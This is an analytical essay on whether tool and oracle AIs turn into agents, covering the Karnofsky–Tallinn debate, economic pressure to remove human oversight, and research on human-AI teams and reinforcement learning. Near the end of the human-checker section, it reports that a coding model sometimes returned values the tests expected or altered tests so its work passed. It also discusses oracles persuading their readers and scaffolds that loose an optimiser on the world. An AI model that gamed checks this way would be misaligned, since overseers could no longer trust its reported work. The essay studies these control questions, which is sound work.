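# Whether tool AIs become agents, and what that means for oracle designs

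## What tools, oracles and agents are, and how the dispute began

A tool AI computes and displays information or plans and leaves every action to a person. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. For well over a decade, people who worry about very capable AI have argued over whether tools could be used instead of agents. If they could, society might get most of the benefit of advanced AI from systems that only answer questions, and would never have to trust a machine to act. Others argue that tools become agents, because competition and convenience push developers and users to let them act.

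The argument took its present form in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small non-profit that studied how to make a superhuman AI safe. Karnofsky's second objection, which readers reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed any artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system roughly as capable as people in all areas) would be an agent. He could find almost no public argument for that assumption.

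### Google Maps and the two steps

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. The program does not score outcomes by whether the driver follows its route, so Karnofsky saw no reason it would deceive anyone. He thought nearly all software worked like this, including programs that could also run in an "agent mode". For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidates with their scores and left a person to give the answer.

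Karnofsky then described the distinction in terms of two steps. Tools and agents share the first step, which is to calculate the action A* that would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D: A* = argmax P(A | D). A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate effects of A* and some other actions that also score well, whereas an agent executes A*. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write whichever second step they like, and Karnofsky believed that most or all modern software allows this separation.

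In this description, P might be travel time, but it is never the effect of the summary on the reader. If a program chose its wording for that effect, the report would itself be an action in pursuit of a goal, and the tool would no longer be distinct from an agent. D is also fixed, so the tool does not collect more data, though it can recommend that somebody should.

Karnofsky conceded that developers could give a tool more autonomy over time by dropping human review of particular data-gathering steps once those steps had proved reliable. He meant this as reassurance, but it also describes how a tool could become an agent through a series of small, individually sensible decisions. He did not say in his objection at what point developers should stop.

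### The exchange with Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had debated the idea by phone and email a year before the critique. Jaan Tallinn is a programmer and a co-founder of Skype. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky sketched his "Google Maps AGI" in a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function, uses a fixed data set to predict the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. He noted that only the prediction function would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

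Tallinn replied that the prediction function was the part that worried him. He also thought the arrangement was unstable, because somebody could connect a trivial "master" program to the oracle, on purpose or through a bug, which would leave a powerful optimiser loose in the world. He pictured a loop that repeatedly queries the oracle for which data packets to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends them.

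Karnofsky largely granted the technical point. When Tallinn asked whether such an extension would be trivial, he answered "Probably though not definitely." He doubted that people would want to make it. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, and that doing so is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Companies have since begun selling driverless rides, which weakens the example, although a self-driving car is far less capable than the superhuman planner he had in mind.

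Tallinn also argued that groups with rival systems would feel enormous pressure to cut the time each system spends waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought the pressure hardly mattered, since the first reckless owner would probably use a tool to build superweapons and win before any rivalry could develop. Although he was the chief defender of tools, he thought they could be dangerous, and he worried more about people misusing them than about the tools acting without instructions.

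### The vocabulary

An oracle is a system, possibly far more capable than people, whose only output is answers to questions. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, similarly defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. These definitions leave open how an oracle works internally, and Karnofsky objected to the usual assumptions about this. The oracles he had read about were either hostile agents trapped in a box or systems carefully built to want to be helpful, whereas his tool had no wants at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, treated tools as a kind of oracle, renaming them "non-self-modifying planning Oracles" in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

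A predictor is a machine-learning model that has learned to estimate what is true or what comes next. Examples are the phone keyboard that suggests your next word and, on a much larger scale, a language model before any further training. A scaffold is ordinary code that feeds inputs to a model, carries out the actions the model proposes and returns the results. A smart-home app does this when it passes a spoken request to a model, switches off the lamp the model names and reports back that the lamp is off. Tallinn's "master" program was a scaffold, though the word was not yet in use. Reinforcement learning is training that strengthens whatever behaviour led to a higher reward, much as a dog learns to sit because sitting has brought it biscuits. Conversion means turning a predictor or a tool into an agent, by a scaffold, further training or both. A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple example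 of an agent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known classification in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. The fourth type, the tool, is a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", a definition from the book that a reader quotes in the follow-up discussion, *Superintelligence 16*. Genies and sovereigns are both agents, and Bostrom thought the difference between them was small. He also held that each type could more or less emulate the others, so choosing a type means choosing an approach to control and does not limit what the system can do.

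Karnofsky moves quickly from the form of a program's output to the conclusion that it has no goals. For him, a program whose last instruction is "report" wants nothing, and describing it as wanting something is a category error. Bostrom treats the form of a system's output separately from whether it has goals. An oracle might be a goalless tool, or it might be a rational agent that can act only through its answers, and these could look identical from the outside for a long time.

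### Agency in degrees

Sharp categories are more useful in arguments than in describing real products. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They split agency into three components, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. In the paper's example, a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match its observations has no preference, but it acquires one if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and the ability to reason.

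Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one of the three would prevent most of the ways people could lose control. This claim matters because, if true, it would make a highly intelligent system safe to build as long as it had no goals or could only answer questions. They do not rely on it fully, and their proposed design restricts both goals and affordances because they think safety measures need redundancy.

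*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead defines agency as observable behaviour that consistently steers outcomes toward specific targets despite obstacles, regardless of inner preferences. An outsider can test for that much more easily. But a system that has a goal and has never had a chance to pursue it will look like a system with no goal, and the argument over oracles depends on telling the two apart. The three components are therefore more useful for this dispute.

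They give a rough ordering of familiar software. A search engine sits near the bottom. It holds a great deal of information, but its affordances are limited to returning a page of ranked links, and a rule that scores pages for relevance to a query takes no account of what the reader does next. If the owner tuned the ranking to keep people clicking, the system would slightly favour some human behaviour over others.

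A chatbot belongs in the middle. According to Bengio and colleagues, the underlying language model is not goal-directed if it was trained only to model human text. Developers typically make it goal-directed afterwards through instruction tuning (further training on examples of instructions that the model should follow) and through reinforcement learning in which human ratings of the answers supply the reward. A plain chatbot can only show text to a person, but Bengio and colleagues observe that even a system confined to a sealed computer has some affordances, because it can interact with its operators.

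A coding agent stands well above both. Someone gives it a bug report, and a scaffold lets the model read and edit the files, run the tests, look at the errors and try again until the tests pass. It can do whatever the user's account permits, and it keeps the same goal throughout the run. The same model may power the chatbot and the coding agent, in which case most of the difference lies in the scaffold. The product works as a tool if the user has to confirm every command, because there is then a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or carry out each step before it takes effect. It becomes an agent once the user switches confirmation off. Grace's summary of Bostrom has a separate axis for this, which she calls oversight, and it may be the easiest one to change in practice.

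### Three questions that people run together

Someone can believe that a superhuman oracle would be perfectly safe but that people would soon turn it into an agent, while someone else can expect oracles to stay oracles and still fear them. These positions call for different remedies. Karnofsky recognized this when people told him that teams racing for power would build agents regardless. He replied that, even if that were so, the answer would be security measures to stop humans from launching unsafe agents, and that theories of how to make an agent friendly would not help with that. Three questions are therefore worth asking separately.

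Writers disagree about whether people will convert tools into agents. Karnofsky expected tools to be the default. Tallinn thought a trivial program would be enough to convert one, and that rivalry would give people a reason to do it. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that markets and armies will systematically favor agents, because users want a task done rather than advice about it. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition selects for more autonomous systems, and they warn that a user could convert even the non-agentic design they propose.

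Researchers disagree about whether acting makes a system more capable, which is a separate question from whether it makes the system more useful to its owner. Branwen says acting does make a system more capable, since the algorithms that learn to choose actions can also learn which data to study and how long to compute. Armstrong suggests in *Tools versus agents* that a superintelligent AI might need goals at some point in its development. Karnofsky's intuition, held without high confidence, was that intelligence consists of considering and scoring actions, both of which come before any execution. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that agency is necessary, at least for science. They think a system without it can generate hypotheses and design good experiments.

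The dispute also concerns whether an oracle would be safe, or even possible, if nobody ever converted it into an agent. Karnofsky held that a tool would be far safer than an agent, provided that its user had good intentions and accepted checks from other people. Armstrong rated it only slightly safer than a free agent, because a plan can succeed by seducing the humans who read it. Before the 2012 exchange, Yudkowsky had argued that a machine needs goals even to decide how to think, so a powerful oracle without goals is not really possible. Bengio and colleagues think it is possible if its training never gives it a reason to prefer one state of the world to another. They would still add a guardrail that estimates the harm of each answer and blocks any answer above a set threshold.

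## The economic case that agents displace tools

Tallinn warned in 2011 that rivals would feel pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a human. Gwern Branwen developed that worry into a general argument in the first half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expects buyers to prefer agents to tools unless the agents are "considerably worse", because people want a job done and have little use for advice about it, and because a person who has to approve each step becomes the slowest part of the process as the machine speeds up.

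### What users and owners want

Branwen argues that agents are worth more than tools because they do the work that tools leave to the user. Someone searching a photo collection wants a particular picture and does not care how the software scores on an image recognition benchmark. An investor wants money and cannot use advice about a share that stays cheap for only a few microseconds. A driver wants to arrive without having to drive.

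The economic case is convincing for chores, which are the only examples Branwen gives, but it is weaker when the person has not yet decided what they want. A patient choosing between two treatments, for example, uses a doctor's advice to form a preference, and an agent that went ahead with one treatment would have to guess which the patient would prefer.

AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* on the If Anyone Builds It site. The site accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who fear this trend.

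The owner of a system can also make it more agentic without asking users to hand over any decisions. Branwen's example is YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a person would watch to using REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The new system accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk that Branwen quotes, the work's lead author called it the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years" and said it could "lead the users toward a different state".

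Viewers still chose every video, and the system could still only show them a list, but its objective now favoured some viewer behaviour over others. A human in the loop offers little protection against that kind of conversion from tool to agent. The evidence for the commercial gain is one engineer's account of his own product. Branwen suspects that something similar has happened to Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, because he assumes Google constantly tests variations on its users and keeps whatever increases use. He gives no evidence for this assumption.

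### The human as the slowest step

Branwen's second reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If the improved part used to take a fraction p of the total time, and it becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes S times faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, S approaches 1/(1 − p). Speeding up a step that takes 10 percent of the total time can save at most 10 percent of the total.

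Branwen applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, then p is 0.5, and even infinitely fast software would only double the speed of the process, a limit that a competitor with no overseer would not face.

He assumes that the human accounts for half the delay and reports no measurements. The human's share is probably much larger. If the software needed a ten-thousandth of a second and the overseer a full second, the overseer would account for 99.99 percent of the delay. Removing the overseer would make each decision about ten thousand times faster, and no firm could compete on speed while a person approved each order.

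Trading is an extreme case, though, because the trader whose order arrives first may take the whole profit. A pension fund that plans to hold a share for ten years loses almost nothing if its committee takes an extra day to decide.

Branwen also mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software lost it hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour in 2012. He finds the disaster unsurprising because the firm could not keep many humans in its loops and stay profitable. When the software misfired, people struggled to find the fault and intervene before the losses mounted. The case supports his view that economic pressure pushes humans out of the loop, but it also shows how much an unsupervised failure can cost.

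A shorter version of the argument, about language models, appears in a comment on *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an entry in a contest for ideas about keeping AI open to human correction. The commenter agrees that predictors are much safer than goal-directed systems but expects people to build agents out of them, because an agent needs no human input between steps and can split a hard problem into easier pieces.

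The second advantage partly reduces to the first. A tool can also suggest how to divide a problem, and its user can feed the pieces back one at a time. But the answer to one piece often determines what the next piece should be, so a large job might take hundreds of exchanges, and the user becomes the slow step again.

Another reader replied that people could misuse any successful alignment method to build dangerous agents, so the danger is not a reason to single out predictors. The commenter agreed, adding that adapting oracles into agents is inevitable. The two practical reasons don't show that it is inevitable, because even real pressure to remove the human can be outweighed by other drawbacks.

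### A job with 40 steps

A hypothetical job shows when a tool AI would lose to an agent. The job has 40 steps, and the AI needs 30 seconds for each, or 20 minutes in total. If the AI works as a tool, it stops after every step while a person spends 3 minutes reviewing its proposal, which adds 120 minutes and brings the total to 140. If it works as an agent, it completes every step without stopping, and the person spends 15 minutes checking the finished work, for a total of 35 minutes.

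The agent is four times faster than the tool, and better hardware would widen the gap. If the AI's own time fell to zero, the tool would still take 120 minutes and the agent would take 15, making it eight times faster.

Now suppose each step has the same independent chance of going wrong, and a single uncorrected error spoils the job. The step-by-step reviewer catches 90 percent of errors and fixes them within the 3 minutes. The agent's final check catches every spoiled job, and the person then reruns the whole job.

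At an error rate of 1 percent per step, the agent has a 0.99^40, or about 67 percent, chance of completing all 40 steps without an error. The average time per success is therefore 35/0.67, or about 52 minutes. The reviewer cuts the tool's error rate to 0.1 percent per step, so 96 percent of its runs succeed and the average time per success is about 146 minutes.

| Error rate per step | Clean runs, agent | Clean runs, tool | Minutes per success, agent | Minutes per success, tool |
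|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 99.6% | 36 | 141 |
| 1% | 67% | 96% | 52 | 146 |
| 3% | 30% | 89% | 118 | 158 |
| 5% | 13% | 82% | 272 | 171 |

The tool requires less time than the agent once the error rate passes about 3.8 percent. These figures don't include any extra time for finding the tool's remaining failures, which slightly favors the tool. But giving the tool the same 15-minute final check would raise its total only to about 161 minutes at a 1 percent error rate and 189 minutes at 5 percent, and the ranking would stay the same at both rates.

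The calculation so far assumes that a failed run wastes only time, but real agents send emails, delete files and spend money before anybody checks the result. At a 1 percent error rate, the agent has about 0.49 failed runs for every success and the tool has about 0.04. The agent saves 93 minutes per success but causes 0.45 more failures, so the tool is the better choice if each failure does damage equivalent to more than about 206 minutes of work, which is less than half a working day. An agent that edits a company's customer records could easily do that much damage, but one that drafts a document rarely will.

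The pressure towards agents therefore depends on how reliable the AI is, how much each check costs and how much damage a failure does. Branwen partly allows for this, accepting that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption, though he thinks the pressure will always be there. He also mentions correlated failures, which the example leaves out. If thousands of customers run the same agent, one flaw can spoil all their jobs on the same day.

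Better models weaken two of these obstacles. When the error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, the agent goes from clearly worse than the tool to clearly better, even if people's tolerance for risk stays the same. The damage from each failure may not fall, and it may rise if people respond to the agent's reliability by giving it more important work.

Users can also choose an arrangement between the two extremes. Suppose the person checks after every ten steps, spends 5 minutes on each check, catches every error and reruns only the faulty block. The person then spends about 44 minutes per success at a 1 percent error rate and about 67 at 5 percent, less than under either of the other arrangements at both rates. A system that takes ten steps without approval is already an agent by the definition used here. So the economic case against approving every step is stronger than the case against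 supervision, at least where the user can undo a faulty block.

### What happened in chess

Chess is Branwen's best-documented case. Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess" in 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue. Each player consults a chess program, or engine, but makes the final decision on every move, so the engine is a tool. Later "freestyle" tournaments also admitted engines playing alone, and players called the human-machine teams centaurs.

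According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the chess engine to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the best human partners, some of whom weren't grandmasters, left most of the play to the engine and picked from its suggestions. From about 2007, he writes, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square. Humans now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves before the game.

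The tournament record broadly supports him, though his date looks early. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaur teams consistently won the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, even though the engines were already superhuman. So a machine can be better than any person at a task and still gain from having a person in charge. The advantage did not last, and in a large freestyle tournament in 2017 an engine finished first and the best centaur came third.

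Shoresh and Loewenstein also ran a simulation that helps explain the decline. They paired two chess programs, Maia and Leela. Maia, which was trained only on human games, played at the level of a strong amateur and stood in for the human. Leela was trained only by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed on a move, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

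When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone averaged 0.40 and Leela alone averaged 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored 0.48, and a deeper search by that engine raised this only to 0.50. A manager that had no instruction in chess, but learned by reinforcement which partner to trust in which positions, reached 0.54. An idealised manager that could simulate everyone's later moves reached 0.80, so combining the partners could have helped far more than it did under either practical manager.

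Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with three versions, each stronger than the last. Both practical managers still produced a team that beat Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the other two. The idealised manager still found gains, so the weaker partner still had some good moves to contribute, but they had become too difficult for the practical managers to recognise.

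These games involved no humans, and Maia is a crude stand-in for a grandmaster who can think ahead. Still, the results suggest that a human partner stops being useful well before running out of good ideas, because nobody can tell which of the human's ideas are good. A person may not be needed to choose between partners either, since a program that was never taught chess chose between equal partners better than an expert engine did.

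*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, reports that ordinary playing strength predicts results less well once a strong engine joins the team, while skill at selecting, configuring and tuning engines starts to matter. This is reassuring about human work, but it does not help the case for tools, because someone who tunes an engine before the game is no longer approving its moves.

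It is fair to ask how far the evidence from chess applies to other work. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a Reddit comment in which Branwen claimed that the centaur era lasted "barely a decade" in chess and a year at best in Go. A reader objected that one cannot generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Branwen replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess while centaurs were winning.

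That answers Kasparov and Cowen well, but the objection remains. The rules of chess determine who has won, so nobody has to explain to the engine what a good result would be. In much other work, that explanation is a large part of what the human provides.

### Whether a human checker improves the result

The best source of evidence from a wider range of tasks is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a preregistered review of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met the criteria, yielding 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each experiment had to measure people alone, the AI alone and the two together, so the researchers could compare every team with its better member.

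Their measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A negative value means the team did worse than whatever the researchers compared it with.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
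| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, an AI adviser helped people, but the team did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Most of the loss came from tasks at which the AI was stronger. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as defenders of tool AI recommend.

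One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows this pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same in both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

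Karnofsky's tool was supposed to explain its reasoning so that the user could judge the recommendation. In these experiments, neither an explanation nor a statement of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well the human and AI together did compared with the better of the two working alone. This weakens one of the main arguments for the design, though a future system might give much better explanations than the systems in the sample did.

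The averages may not apply to agents, for several reasons. About 85 percent of the effect sizes concern choices from a fixed set of options, which are very different from a 40-step job. Results also varied enormously between experiments. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024, according to MIT Sloan (2024), but its newest experiments date from mid-2023, before most of today's agents existed. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their results were slightly positive on average, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

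Most of the studies also measured performance by a single quantity, such as accuracy, which treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, rare mistakes can be extremely harmful. A human who slightly worsens average performance may still be worth including if they prevent some of those mistakes.

Branwen doubts that pilots make flying safer overall, because human error now causes the great majority of airline accidents. But accident records leave out the flights on which a pilot noticed a problem and fixed it. Without a count of those flights, the share of accidents that pilots cause does not show whether planes would be safer without them.

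The experiments cast doubt on the assumption, in the 40-step example, that a reviewer catches 90 percent of errors. At an error rate of 5 percent per step, the reviewer has to catch about two thirds of the errors for the tool to still take less time per success than the agent. If the reviewer catches only half, each success takes about 385 minutes with the tool and 272 with the agent. The example also ignores reviewers who "correct" steps that were right, as some of the people judging hotel reviews must have done.

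Branwen expects people to get worse at checking a tool as they use it, because they come to trust it, check it less, and lose the skill to check it, like drivers who follow satellite navigation. He adds that OpenAI struggled to get good human ratings for training GPT-3 and GPT-4 because raters readily accepted answers that were fluent but wrong.

The agent also relies on a human check, the single inspection at the end. Anthropic reported that its early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when working as a coding agent, occasionally returned the values a test expected without solving the general problem, or altered the test itself, according to a passage quoted in If Anyone Builds It. A person who checked only whether the tests passed would have approved that work. If the final inspection in the 40-step job missed one failure in five, about 9 percent of accepted jobs would be faulty at a 1 percent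 error rate, compared with about 4 percent under step-by-step review.

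## The case that acting makes a system more capable

The economic argument would hold even if tools and agents were equally intelligent. In the second half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own computations, data, experiments and outside resources will learn faster and infer better than one that cannot. If he is right, people who use only tools will get worse answers, as well as having to carry out the work themselves.

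### Choosing what to compute and what to learn from

Branwen groups these choices by where they occur. Some happen inside a single computation, as when an image classifier uses most of its computation on the ambiguous part of a photo. Others happen during training, when a program can decide how far to adjust the model after each batch of examples. A system can also choose its data. A classifier trained on 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat improves faster if it can request more cats. Automated search can choose the model's design, such as its number of layers, which researchers otherwise find by trial and error. Finally, a system can act on its surroundings, like a robot arm that tries a grip, drops the object and tries another.

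Choosing its own data helps a learner because it gains almost nothing from data it already predicts well, which is most data. The benefit is easiest to calculate for active learning, in which the learner picks the examples to be labelled. Suppose a glass panel cracks under any load above some threshold between 0 and 1, and the learner wants to locate that threshold to within 0.001. If the test loads are random, it learns only that the threshold lies between the heaviest load the glass survived and the lightest one that cracked it. With n random tests, neighbouring loads are about 1/n apart, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 tests.

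A learner that picks its own loads starts at 0.5. The result rules out half the scale, and the learner next tests the middle of what remains. After n tests, the threshold lies in an interval of length 1/2^n, so ten tests locate it to within a thousandth, since 2^10 is 1,024. For an error of ε, random testing takes on the order of 1/ε tests and chosen testing takes about log₂(1/ε), so the advantage of choosing grows with the precision required. Locating the threshold to within a millionth would take about a million random tests or 20 chosen ones.

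Branwen acknowledges that this is a toy problem. When labels are sometimes wrong, the learner has to repeat tests and the advantage shrinks. The example also doesn't require an agent. The halving rule takes a few lines of code, and Karnofsky always allowed a tool to recommend that somebody collect more data. A tool that recommends each load for an engineer to test needs the same ten tests. Relying on the engineer adds delay, which is again the economic argument for agents, but it doesn't reduce accuracy.

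### From imitation to self-play

Branwen's historical example is AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players. Its developers first trained it to predict the next move in a collection of human games. As a predictor, it played at about the level of a professional. They then rewarded it for winning games against itself, and it became superhuman.

With self-play, the program no longer had to resemble a human player, and its training data included positions that appeared in none of the human games. Programs that learn only from human games can have serious difficulty with an opponent who mirrors their moves. Mirroring is such a poor strategy that people don't use it, so the game records contain no reply to it.

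AlphaGo is good evidence that acting helps a system learn. But it practiced only in simulated games, and the finished program could have displayed its preferred move and left a person to play it, as the engines in centaur teams did. Acting during training can therefore produce a better tool. Go also has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a computer can play millions of practice games at almost no risk. A system that recommends medical treatments has no simulator of comparable quality.

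### The superset proof

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can decline every action except reporting an answer, so anything a tool can do, an agent can do as well. Let T be the set of strategies open to a tool and A the larger set open to an agent. Because A contains all of T, for any score V:

max V over A ≥ max V over T

Giving a system more options cannot make its best option worse. Branwen's argument requires that the agent have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. He also accepts that someone could agree with the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent, since it shows only that agents are at least as intelligent as tools.

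The conditions matter because the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers only have the system their training finds. A larger set of possibilities is harder to search. A task with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion possible sequences, and if only one of them earns a reward, random trial will almost never find it.

Branwen uses this difficulty as an argument for agents. A record of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a tool would have nothing to learn from, while an agent could keep improving on its best attempt so far. This works only if some attempts partly succeed, because an agent that fails completely every time has nothing to improve on either. Branwen writes that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", and he admits that giving a system more choices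 makes it harder to build and often more expensive to train.

The proof compares strategies only by their score, V, and does not consider safety. The larger set includes every harmful strategy that a tool could not carry out, and if V leaves out the harm, one of those may score highest. So a person could accept the proof and still choose the best tool over the best agent.

### What counts as an action

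The meaning of "action" also changes as the argument moves from the computation to the outside world. A classifier that concentrates on one corner of a photo has no goal concerning anything outside the photo. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, it has gained intelligence, but its affordances and goals are unchanged. The same is true when a program tunes the number of layers before anyone uses the model. Affordances grow only when the system can send queries to the internet or run experiments.

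Branwen lists attention, the mechanism that lets a network weight some parts of its input more heavily than others, among his main examples of the advantage of agency. But attention is also the central component of the transformer, the design behind GPT and other language models, and developers used it to build the most capable predictors up to that time.

Branwen answers that no hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, only layers, and that a system can do more as it learns to model and control more of them. He points out that drivers follow Google Maps, which changes the traffic that Google Maps then has to predict. That is true, and it rules out the idea of a tool with no effect on the world. But Karnofsky's test was whether a program picks its output for the sake of the effect, and a program can influence traffic without doing so. Branwen's examples show that many kinds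 of learned choice improve performance, though a tool can make most of those choices too.

### The intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a different reply in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, a May 2023 post on his blog Windows on Theory. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no plans of its own. Barak thinks a language model can similarly supply intelligence to the person or AI agent using it.

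His argument is based on an estimate that 99.9 percent of the computation behind a system such as GPT-3.5 went into predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then added a light "adapter" that made it a useful chatbot. He thinks this division is unavoidable because no developer could run trillions of training steps if the model had to act and wait for a reward at each one.

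Barak expects people to build agents on top of predictors, with most of the intelligence coming from the predictor. Many agents with competing goals could then share the same underlying model. He thinks this makes a single dominant AI less likely, but does not necessarily make the world safer. He does not claim that tools can match the economic value of agents, or that humans must stay in the loop.

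The share of computation is a poor measure of what each stage contributes, since a short final stage could add something that the long first stage never would. Barak's figure also describes the models of early 2023. But researchers can test his account. If the predictor provides nearly all of a system's capability, reinforcement learning should mostly bring out abilities that the predictor already had.

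### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, made that test possible. Developers give a language model problems with checkable answers, let it write out long solutions, and reinforce the solutions that reach the right answer. Because the model's only action is to write text, these experiments test whether learning from rewards adds ability, but not whether access to the outside world does.

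The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts has a pass@1 of 2 percent and a pass@128 of about 92 percent. If training raises pass@1 and leaves pass@k unchanged at large k, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If pass@k also rises at large k, the model can now solve some problems that it could not solve before.

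Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but their base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained counterpart. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

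Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. They have weaker evidence that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions, because they measured the probability that the base model assigned to those solutions on only two competition problems.

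They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend what a base model could solve. The student learned from static text, which seems to support Barak, but the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, so the text may have contained the results of the teacher's exploration.

The rise in pass@1 is a real improvement for users, because a correct answer somewhere among 128 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. Repeated sampling from a predictor can replace some of the training when a program can check the answer, as with code that has thorough tests, but not when the answer is a legal argument or a business plan.

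### When training goes beyond the base model

Later studies found that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range in some circumstances. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what each had seen. The models first learned from arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length then improved pass@1 on them but left pass@128 unchanged, as in the earlier study. But when the reinforcement learning problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than the models had seen before, pass@128 on longer problems rose by as much as 42 percent.

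In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues moved the problems into a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Training then helped only if that setting had already appeared in enough of the model's original data. A share of 0.1 percent was too little, and 1 percent was enough.

The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained one-billion-parameter model. Its pass@1 on grade-school mathematics rose from about 2 to 18 percent, and its pass@32 rose as well. When they trained the model to imitate worked solutions first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that the imitation stage causes the narrowing.

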